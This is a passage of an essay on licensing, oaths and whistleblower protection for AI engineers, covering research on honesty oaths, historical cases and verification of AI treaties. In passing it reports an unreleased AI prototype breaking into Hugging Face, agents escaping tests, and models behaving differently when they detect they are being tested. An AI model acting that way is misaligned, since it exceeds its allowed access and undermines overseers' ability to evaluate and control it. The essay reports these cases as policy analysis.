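The same standards are supposed to protect dissent. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them negligently. Likewise, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to publish them. In an interview reported in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), Sharma said a profession would let engineers oppose an order "without having to resign". A licence doesn't by itself stop a company from firing them, which is a matter for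 employment and whistleblower law.

A licence would help the engineer with the failed test much more than any of the oaths, provided the profession had already written a rule against releasing a model that gives untrained people real help with a pathogen. She could refuse and cite the rule. Her manager could look for someone else, but every licensed engineer in the company would face the same rule, and so would the manager if he held a licence. If somebody released the model anyway, she could report that person to the licensing board.

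### Gaps in the proposal

Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities from licensing because they don't sell to the public. She compares them to medical researchers, who don't need a licence to experiment in a laboratory. The exemption made more sense in 2025 than it does now. It could have covered the OpenAI team whose unreleased prototype broke into Hugging Face. Sharma said in October 2026 that she had not expected AI to go rogue so soon. A licence meant to prevent such accidents would have to cover work inside the leading laboratories, whether or not they sell the result.

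The standard of care depends on customary practice, which causes another difficulty. If every leading company released models after weak tests, an engineer who did the same would probably win in court. The profession would have to set a standard above current practice, but many of the people who know enough to write it work for those companies.

Malpractice insurance is also too small to cover the largest harms. A typical American doctor's policy pays up to $1 million per claim. A serious cyberattack can cause $1 billion in harm, a thousand times that limit. Suing individuals makes sense for a faulty medical tool, but only companies or governments could pay for a catastrophe.

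Sharma acknowledges that existing boards have failed. State medical boards have too little staff and money, and tolerate much poor care. Other boards protect practitioners' incomes more than the public. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists dominated, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to the board. Licensing has spread to nearly a third of American workers, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma replies that even harsh critics of licensing accept it where customers can't judge the work themselves, which is true of AI.

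Accounting is a weaker example of what oaths and licences can achieve. Sharma cites it as a profession that raised its standards after each crisis, but this also means that crises continued despite the earlier reforms. Arthur Andersen's auditors held licences and had a professional code when they approved Enron's accounts.

She said in October that professionalising AI is "not a quick fix" and that engineers first need ways to meet and share what they know. A profession that grows this way would come too late if superintelligence arrives on Altman's timetable.

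### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) gave four reasons to doubt that these principles would work as they do in medicine. However, he thought it odd that governments license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a doctor's judgement, and he suggested that licensing start with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems.

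His first reason is that AI developers have no common aim. Doctors disagree about a great deal, but they are all supposed to serve the patient. A developer's work may affect a customer, the customer's clients and millions of strangers, whose interests conflict, and the company has duties to its shareholders. A licence could add a legal duty to the public that takes priority over the employer's orders, as civil engineers' codes already do, but it couldn't settle what the public wants. For example, one person's privacy safeguard may prevent the monitoring that would protect somebody else. The objection is weaker for the dangers that international oversight is meant to address. Most countries already agree about those, as Brundage notes, so a licence limited to a few such harms would have a common aim.

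AI developers also lack a shared professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and medicine's rules improved after later scandals. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi doctors' experiments, and a 1974 American law on research followed Tuskegee. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits, and the codes of their main professional associations are short and theoretical. A licensing board could begin to build a record by publishing its decisions in real cases, with the Hugging Face intrusion an obvious early one, but it couldn't supply 170 years of experience. Doctors learned much of what they know from patients who came to harm, and it isn't acceptable to learn that way about a danger that might happen only once.

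The third gap is the lack of a method for turning principles into practice. Doctors seldom consult broad principles when treating patients. They follow hospital policies and earlier cases, and can take hard questions to an ethics committee. AI principles such as "fairness" or "human dignity" leave developers to choose a meaning, and two sincere people can choose opposite ones. A licence could help by forcing somebody to decide what a principle requires, for example by requiring a second team to repeat every failed safety test before release. But somebody also has to know which tests predict harm. Sharma answers that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing how they work. That is true, but doctors can measure a drug's effects on thousands of patients in a trial. Unlike those patients, recent AI models sometimes behave differently because they detect that they are being tested.

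Licences are best at fixing weak accountability. A professional association for software engineers can expel a member, but that person can keep working in the same job. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises the question of who AI standards could be imposed on if there is no profession. A licensing law would create a group of people to whom the standards could apply. For frontier models, that group might need no more than tens of thousands of members, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate.

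Mittelstadt also warns that codes for individuals draw attention to unethical engineers and away from unethical companies. This seems right in the case of the engineer with the failed test, because her manager and whoever set the release date had more to do with the decision than she did. Licences for engineers would therefore have to be combined with rules for companies, as doctors' licences are combined with rules for hospitals.

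### Harm that nobody in particular caused

In surgery, it is usually clear who performed the operation. Mittelstadt notes that AI systems, by contrast, are often created by large teams from several disciplines and countries. No single member understands the whole system, and a failure is hard to trace to one decision. When the system fails, each engineer may still have done acceptable work on a small part of it.

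Sharma's answer comes from civil engineering. In 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The builders replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one, and the joints under the upper walkway had to carry the weight of both. The engineers approved the change without checking the new load. One of them argued that each person in the design process was responsible only for his own part. The professional society's committee rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri revoked two engineers' licences.

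An AI company could have a similar seal. One licensed engineer would approve each release and be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. Nobody could then say that the problem belonged to another team, and the engineer would have a strong reason to ask awkward questions. But no engineer can calculate what a frontier model will do in the way that a structural engineer who suspected the walkway could have calculated its load in an afternoon. The seal could therefore only confirm that the team ran the agreed tests and reported the results honestly, though that would still have exposed the release on Friday.

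A seal on the finished product would also come too late to prevent accidents in testing. Before running a dangerous experiment, the company would need a second signature on a statement of what the agents could reach and who was watching them. The company might give this job to a junior employee who signs without checking. The board could reduce that risk by requiring that the signatory have the authority to stop the work.

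### Engineers in another country

A doctor and a patient are usually in the same place, so it is clear which state's licence the doctor needs. When they talk by video, American states generally require the doctor to hold a licence where the patient is. A government could apply the same rule to AI and require a locally licensed engineer to sign off on any model sold in the country, wherever the team works. If the United States did this, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply, and American companies could not avoid the requirement by moving their release teams abroad.

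The rule would not reach a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the United States. An agent could escape from a test at such a laboratory and attack an American server, and no American licence would be at risk. Anyone could also download a foreign model's published weights, even if no engineer had signed for them. Sharma accepts that her country can't solve this alone. She told Gosier that comparably powerful models are coming out of China, and that there is little incentive for that to stop without a multilateral agreement.

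The Washington Accord of 1989 is a small precedent for such an agreement. Under it, the bodies that accredit engineering degrees in different countries recognise one another's decisions, and China's accrediting body joined in 2016. The accord covers degrees, not licences, but countries could begin the same way with AI by agreeing on what frontier engineers must learn about safety. They might later agree on tests that a system must pass before a licensed engineer signs off on it. Each government would still discipline its own engineers, so an engineer in either country who refused an order from a military laboratory would have to defend the refusal to the government that gave the order.

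## Whether oaths and codes change conduct

An oath or code could influence an engineer who has to decide whether to release a model that failed its safety test in three ways. Swearing an oath might change her motives, so that she cares more about strangers and less about her bonus. A code might inform her judgement, for example by listing the test results that her profession treats as a reason to stop. If she already wants to refuse, she could cite a published rule to her manager. Most of the experiments concern motives and judgement, while the evidence on citing a published rule comes mainly from history.

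### Programmers who read a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972. D'Agostino quotes some of its instructions, including "avoid harm" and "be honest and trustworthy".

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine starting work as lead developer at a new company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, many adapted from questions programmers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

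The code made no detectable difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The researchers had told both groups that ethics mattered, so the study compared the code with a general appeal to behave well. Each group also had only about 50 professionals. When opinion on a dilemma is evenly split, a study of that size is likely to detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also only said what they would do, which is easier than doing it.

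None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases could influence developers where a code doesn't. That seems plausible, because a case shows what can follow from an ordinary-looking task. It would not have helped at Volkswagen itself, where engineers already knew what was wrong and objected to their managers, but did not go to the authorities.

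Research outside computing is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues list several earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code of ethics, and others that found no effect.

### The Ten Commandments and the signature at the top

Psychologists have spent years looking for cheap ways to make people more honest, and two of their most famous results have collapsed.

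In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported an experiment in which students marked their own puzzles and could win money for correct answers. Students who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed about 1.5 fewer correct answers than students who had listed ten books. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment by 25 laboratories. Among the 4,674 people in their main analysis, those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed 0.11 more correct answers than those who had listed books, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

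In a 2012 paper, researchers claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign the declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Government agencies adopted the idea. The same researchers and two colleagues tested it again on about 5,800 people, and in 2020 they reported no effect. The next year, outside analysts showed that somebody had fabricated the data in the 2012 paper's largest test, which used mileage reports to a car insurer. The journal then retracted the paper.

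Neither result concerned a professional oath. But if the case for an oath rests on research showing that moral reminders work, its strength depends on which studies it cites.

### Twenty-one ways to promise honesty

A much larger test gives a better idea of what a promise can do. For Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, 44 researchers suggested 98 ideas, from which the group chose 20 oaths to compare with a plain one and with no oath at all. (Two authors of both failed studies took part, but the group registered its plans in advance and made its data public.)

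The 21,506 British and American participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income. A 35% tax on the income they reported went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. The table gives results for six of the 22 groups.

| What participants promised | Income reported, as a share of true income | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
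| To give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| To be honest about their income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| To be honest, having accepted that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To be honest, sworn on their honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| To be honest, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths worked detectably better than no oath. The most effective named the exact behaviour or stated the rule, while appeals to honour, trust and good character had little effect. Once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the elaborate versions did detectably better than the plain oath, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

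If the ranking holds, most of the oaths written for AI may work poorly, because they ask for restraint, honesty and wisdom, whereas the oaths that worked best referred to a specific report the person was about to make. A promise made when a model is released, such as "I have reported every failed safety test on this model", would be closer to the oaths that worked best. Whoever drafts it should test several versions, because the researchers who chose the 20 oaths had almost no success in predicting which would work best.

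Zickfeld and colleagues did not compare an oath with the same sentence presented as plain information, so the promise may have mattered less than the clearer rule. If so, the most effective oaths informed people's judgement without changing their motives.

The stakes were also tiny. The average participant earned 49 pence, so reporting nothing saved about 17 pence, and no boss was asking anyone to lie. Participants who swore the oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, against 85.0% for those who swore a few minutes earlier, before the sorting task. An engineer who swears an oath at graduation, by contrast, may not face a serious decision for ten years.

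Across the wider research, honesty oaths have a small positive effect. An earlier review of 124 measurements, which Zickfeld and colleagues cite, found an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. Correcting for unpublished failed studies reduced this to as little as 0.14. Zickfeld and colleagues' own average was 0.09.

Oaths may also deter some kinds of lie more than others. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, signing an oath reduced dishonest messages in a game from 56% to 41%, though the evidence for that overall drop was weak. The oath had much more effect on lies that cheated the other player than on lies that benefited both players. An oath might therefore do less to stop an engineer from playing down a failed test if she tells herself that everyone at the company gains, even though the public bears the risk.

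### The Dutch banker's oath

Since January 2015, everyone who works in a Dutch bank has had to swear an oath at a ceremony and sign it. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre, obey the rules, keep confidences and act openly.

For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 professional mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large banks. Each shopper posed as a customer who wanted to buy an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings. A calculator from the Dutch budgeting institute advised keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could buy the car without borrowing. A loan would cost the customer more but earn money for the bank.

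| What the customer said first | Advisers who favoured the loan |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 31 of 67 (46%) |
| Asked what the banker's oath was for | 20 of 67 (30%) |
| Complained that their own bank put profits first, and asked how this one protected its clients | 24 of 67 (36%) |

Asking about the oath seems to have helped, though a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time by chance alone. Weitzel and Kirchler found no change in how strongly, on average, advisers recommended the loan over the savings. Asking about the oath mostly led to more neutral advice.

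Only the question that mentioned the oath had a statistically significant effect, but the two questions produced results just four advisers apart, a difference that could easily be luck. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the oath has a special force.

All the advisers had sworn the oath, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder, not of the oath itself. Nobody knows how many would have favoured the loan if the law had never existed. But less than five years after the whole industry had promised to put customers first, nearly half of the advisers who got no reminder recommended a product their customer didn't need.

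The reminder came from a customer who knew the public text and brought it up, which is some evidence that it helps to have a standard people can cite. When Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals why the customer's question might work, the most common answer (30%) was that such a customer might file a complaint. Another 25% thought the question created a sense of moral obligation.

The Dutch bankers' oath comes with a disciplinary system, so a complaint can have consequences. *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers*, an evaluation by Herregodts, Winter and colleagues (2024), attributes the system partly to a wish to back the oath with penalties. The banking association NVB's rulebook, *Tuchtrechtreglement bancaire sector*, provides for a disciplinary committee and a committee of appeal. Penalties range from a reprimand to a fine or a temporary ban from working in banking.

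The committees have ruled on few cases. Weitzel and Kirchler count 3 in 2016, 11 in 2017, 24 in 2018 and 21 in 2019, which is on average roughly one ruling a year for every 5,900 of the about 87,000 employees under oath. Typical cases involve staff who forged a signature or looked up the accounts of people they knew. Banks want to stop such conduct anyway, so they have good reason to report it. They have less reason to report an adviser who sells too many loans, because the sales benefit the bank, and the customer may never notice.

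A disciplinary board for AI engineers would probably have the same blind spot. It would hear about an engineer who copied confidential files long before it heard about one who approved a weak safety test because her manager wanted to launch.

### Orders from above

Nobody in authority told the participants in these experiments to do the wrong thing. An older experiment on nurses suggests that such orders matter a lot.

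In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned each of 22 nurses on duty in American hospitals and told her to give a patient 20 mg of a drug. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses prepared the dose, which was in fact harmless, and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

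This is a reason to distrust any study that asks developers what they would do. It also suggests that people may break a written rule when a confident caller tells them to. A pledge dating from 1893, which many American nurses recited, contained the same conflict. They promised not to "knowingly administer any harmful drug", but also to help the doctor loyally.

In a later version of the experiment, in 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson had a doctor order an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues. This time, 16 of the 18 nurses did not comply. Times had changed, and both samples were small, but knowing the danger and having somebody to ask probably made refusal easier.

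AI developers often have colleagues to ask, but they rarely have a stated limit to point to, like the maximum dose on a drug label. Nobody can state the point at which a frontier model becomes dangerous, so a manager can always argue that an engineer's worry is speculative. A code that specified an unacceptable test result would make that argument harder to win.

### Doctors who killed

Some of the worst abuses of the last century depended on doctors.

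Between January 1940 and August 1941, German doctors helped murder about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients in gas chambers. They selected the victims from questionnaires and released the gas. Other doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and D'Agostino cites these experiments as proof that the Hippocratic oath does not prevent medical harm.

These doctors had ethical rules. Government guidelines of 1931 required consent for medical experiments, and the Nazis never repealed them. From 1939 German medical students also had to attend lectures on ethics. The historians Florian Bruns and Tessa Chelouche found that these lectures taught that a doctor's duty to the health of the nation and race came before any duty to the individual patient. Professional teaching can evidently change motives for the worse when the people who control it have terrible aims.

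A vague oath can also be interpreted to justify almost anything. A doctor imprisoned at Auschwitz asked the SS doctor Fritz Klein how he reconciled the killing with his oath. Klein answered that he would cut a diseased appendix out of a body, and that the Jews were the appendix in the body of mankind.

Some doctors refused. Gottfried Ewald, a professor of psychiatry in Göttingen, declined in August 1940 to help select patients and put his objections in writing. He kept his post. The programme had plenty of other doctors and continued without him.

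The Soviet biological weapons programme also employed doctors, including Ken Alibek of Biopreparat. The oath the Soviet Union introduced for doctors in 1971 committed them to protecting health, following communist morality and honouring their responsibility to the Soviet state. A doctor ordered to make anthrax for the army could use the commitment to the state to justify obeying.

Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same work. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. He resigned within weeks. His own account may flatter him, and the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time. Still, learning what the rival was doing seems to have swayed him when his oath had not. AI engineers likewise justify carrying on by saying that somebody else will build the system anyway. Inspections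 that showed what competitors were doing might weaken that excuse more than any promise could.

Auschwitz and Biopreparat show that a medical oath is not enough to restrain doctors when their government wants them to break it. They don't prove that such oaths are useless, because historians study these cases for how badly things went, and nobody has counted the doctors who quietly refused similar work because of their oath.

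### Guidelines for chemists and biologists

Scientists have since written codes aimed directly at weapons. In 2015 a group of chemists from more than 20 countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with support from the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The guidelines state that chemistry should benefit people and the environment, and they cover topics including education, safety, security and oversight. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines followed in 2021 and set out ten principles for biologists, from obeying the law to managing the risks of research. Both are voluntary and are meant to help universities and scientific societies write their own codes.

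The effect of oaths and codes on weapons work is almost impossible to measure. Few chemists are asked to make a weapon, and one who refuses because of the Hague guidelines may never mention it. A government that runs a secret programme is also unlikely to hire people who object, or to let them read out a code at meetings.

The guidelines are more likely to inform the much larger number of scientists who have never considered how someone could misuse their work. Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, who held seminars for life scientists in many countries from the mid-2000s, found that few had thought much about this or knew much about the Biological Weapons Convention. A biologist who learns from a code that her experiment could help a weapons maker may redesign it or ask for advice, without any change in her character.

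Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed the Tianjin guidelines with an international network of science academies, at a time when relations between the Chinese and American governments were poor. American and Chinese AI researchers could probably agree on a similar text long before their governments agreed on inspections. The text would give both sides the same words for what they consider unacceptable, but neither side could use it to find out what the other was doing.

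### When a public rule has force

In February 2006 California was about to execute Michael Morales by lethal injection. A federal judge was not sure the drugs would prevent pain, and one of the options he gave the state was to have an anaesthetist present. Two agreed to attend. Hours before the execution, they learned they might have to step in if the prisoner woke up or was in pain, and they withdrew on ethical grounds. The American Medical Association's code had long forbidden doctors to take part in executions. The state could not find a replacement willing to do what the court required, and it has not executed anyone since.

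The doctors' refusal mattered because the rule was specific and public, and because the court had required a medical professional. The same code has had much less effect in other states, which have found doctors willing to take part. Some have passed laws that protect those doctors from losing their licences. Since the code was the same across the country, its effect depended largely on whether the state could manage without the doctors who followed it.

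An AI company can usually find someone else. Suppose that ten engineers are able to release a dangerous model, and each would refuse with a probability of 50%. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%.

If a very effective code raised the probability of refusal to 90%, the company would still find a willing engineer 65% of the time.

Reporting works the other way round, because one person is enough. If each of the ten would tell an outsider about the failed test with a probability of only 5%, the chance that somebody does is

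1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Raising the individual figure to 10% brings the total to 65%. An oath with the small effects seen in the experiments could therefore meaningfully change the chance that outsiders hear about a danger, while hardly affecting whether the company can go ahead.

These calculations assume that each engineer decides alone. In practice, the first person to object openly probably makes it easier for the next, especially if both can cite the same rule. But if one engineer is fired for objecting, the other nine may well go quiet just as quickly.

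## Refusing orders and reporting violations

Employees often know things that satellites and sensors can't detect, and a single report can expose a violation. A treaty could therefore give people who work on a restricted technology the right, or even the duty, to report violations to inspectors.

### Societal verification

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) traces the idea of having individuals report disarmament violations to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist from the Manhattan Project. In 1958 the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a clause for a revised UN Charter that would require anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a UN inspection service. The service could offer rewards and asylum, and no country could punish the informant. Szilard later suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would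 pay and get back if the report proved false. Cold War fears of spying pushed these plans aside, and governments came to rely on satellites.

Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, revived the idea after the Soviet Union collapsed. He argued that methods with a 90–95% chance of catching a violation are good enough for most weapons, but not for a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons, because a few hidden bombs would let one government blackmail the others. He therefore wanted the treaty to require every member to make reporting violations a legal right and a civic duty. Telling an international body about a secret bomb would then be lawful, whereas today it may be treason. Rotblat also wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. The MIRI draft treaty would track AI researchers in a similar way, but gives the job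 to governments.

Rotblat's evidence that people would report violations was a 1958 poll in six democracies. At least half of those asked in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84%, compared with 69% of everyone else. But such answers are poor predictors of behavior, as the study of nurses and telephone orders showed.

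He also worried about hoaxes, since a government could discredit the system by flooding it with false reports. He proposed ignoring anonymous reports and perhaps punishing deliberate lies, though this would also deter honest people who were afraid. No arms control treaty has such a system. Supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

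### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona. He photographed the site before quitting in October 1985, and gave the pictures to *The Sunday Times* in September 1986. Two nuclear experts spent weeks checking his account, which indicated that Israel had enough material for up to 150 weapons. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) notes that informed people in Britain and the United States already knew about the programme, but the public had not known how large it was.

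Israeli agents drugged and abducted Vanunu in Rome before the story appeared, and took him to Israel by ship. After a secret trial he spent 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has not let him leave the country or speak to foreigners without permission. Amnesty International's *Israel* (2014) points out that he served his whole sentence, so these are not parole conditions. Norway, Sweden and Ireland turned down his asylum applications because he was not on their soil. In 2019 Israel's Supreme Court upheld the restrictions, reasoning that he might publish what he knew, which was by then more than 30 years old.

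Vanunu's disclosure was excellent as verification because he supplied photographs from inside a building that no inspector could enter, and outside experts could check them. But Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a breach of it, and Israel kept its weapons. Rotblat's clause would not have protected him, since it would bind only countries that accepted it.

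His case also suggests that the 1958 poll was far too optimistic. Thousands of people had worked at Dimona by 1986, and Vanunu is the only one known to have taken proof to the press.

### Reporting from a closed state

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* shows how many people might notice a violation at an AI company. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants could also notice an undeclared data centre.

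If each of 287 people has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. If a government confines the secret to ten people, that chance falls to about 10%. If each person has only a 1 in 3,000 chance of reporting, which may be closer to the record at Dimona, the chance that at least one of the 287 will report is about 9%.

An employee in a closed state may have no safe way to send a report. Encryption doesn't help much if a camera is watching the keyboard or the state has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest regular visits in person:

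- The company sends its relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a visit gives nobody away.
- Inspectors check that the right people have come, for example by looking at their publications and asking questions that someone in that job could answer.
- Each employee reads what the company has declared about her own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's guards can see. She then tells the inspectors whether it is true.
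- Both governments agree in advance on what she may reveal, so that she doesn't hand over trade secrets.

The third step is especially clever because an employee can expose a violation she didn't know about. For example, if the company declared that her project used 2,000 chips but she remembers it using 8,000, inspectors can investigate the discrepancy.

Baker and colleagues also suggest rewards for reports that can be confirmed independently. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the fines their tips lead to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Asylum may matter more than money to an employee in a closed state. Inspectors could also interview staff who don't want to reveal anything, because their accounts may contradict one another. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments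 could abuse them.

A secure building protects a source's conversation with inspectors, but it doesn't protect the source afterward. If inspectors act on a fact that only five people knew, the state has only five suspects, whose families may also be at risk. Inspectors could wait, or visit several sites to disguise their reason for visiting one, but a delay gives the violator more time.

The weapons inspections in Iraq show how hard it is to interpret scientists' silence. In November 2002 the Security Council gave UN inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted. The American government treated the refusals as evidence of concealment, but Iraq turned out to have no stocks of banned weapons, so most of those who refused probably had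 none to hide. It is just as easy to mistake silence for evidence that no weapons programme exists. Biopreparat's staff kept a real one largely secret for about 15 years.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of these incentives would work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

### The protection AI workers have now

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements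 silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

Governments have since closed part of that gap.

| | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Does a foreign or international body count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Current and former staff, if their company agrees | Concerns about risk | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation; the public if no such process exists | Possibly, as the expert organisation |
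| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues | No |
| EU channel, open since November 2025 | People with a work connection to an AI developer | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office; they can also go to their employer or national authorities | Yes, an EU body |
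| US federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a specific danger | The federal government, including Congress | Not in the sponsor's description |

SB 53 is the first of these to give some American AI workers legal protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. But under the text that the California Legislature passed, the employee must reasonably believe that the danger is specific and substantial and comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' message board in late May 2026 might have struggled to argue that it threatened harm on that scale. This protection would not have applied to her at all unless her job included handling such risks.

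Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts or refuse to take part in them. SB 53 makes that law more useful by fining large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published safety rules. If a manager orders an engineer to release a model that failed its safety test, and the company's published rules forbid the release, releasing it would break state law and she could probably refuse with legal protection. A company could avoid giving her that protection by publishing vaguer rules.

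SB 53 also makes it easier to prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without such a rule, these cases are hard to win. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

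The EU's channel accepts anonymous reports, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But national courts in Europe apply that protection, so it would do little for an engineer who loses her job in San Francisco.

The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what form their work on AI will take. Twenty-two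 groups support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office.

None of the American measures would clearly protect an engineer who told an international inspectorate about a banned training run. US trade secret law makes an exception for confidential reports of suspected crimes to federal, state and local officials, but doesn't mention foreign or international ones. An AI treaty could deal with this in one clause requiring each member to recognise the inspectorate as a lawful recipient of such reports, which is most of what Rotblat asked for.

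### People who refused or resigned

Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in 1944 had no visible effect on it. He later wrote that security officers had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. His example therefore could not influence anyone at Los Alamos, though he became influential later through Pugwash.

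Google's staff protested much more loudly in 2018, when several thousand of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. The protest worked because losing one contract would hurt Google less than losing a lot of engineers who were hard to replace. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

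Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post had 153 million views in 36 hours, according to an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Two Anthropic researchers publicly backed his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

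Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier appeared days later, followed by the other companies' pledges and the White House accord. Coxon's resignation may have made it easier to say these things in public, but it does not seem to have prompted them. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over several months and cited the Hugging Face intrusion, while Sam Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. No binding federal rules followed that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

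An inspector could not have done much with Coxon's judgement of where the industry is heading, whereas Vanunu's photographs were evidence about a particular building. A public resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it also removes a worried person from the place where she might have seen a violation.

### Codes for the models themselves

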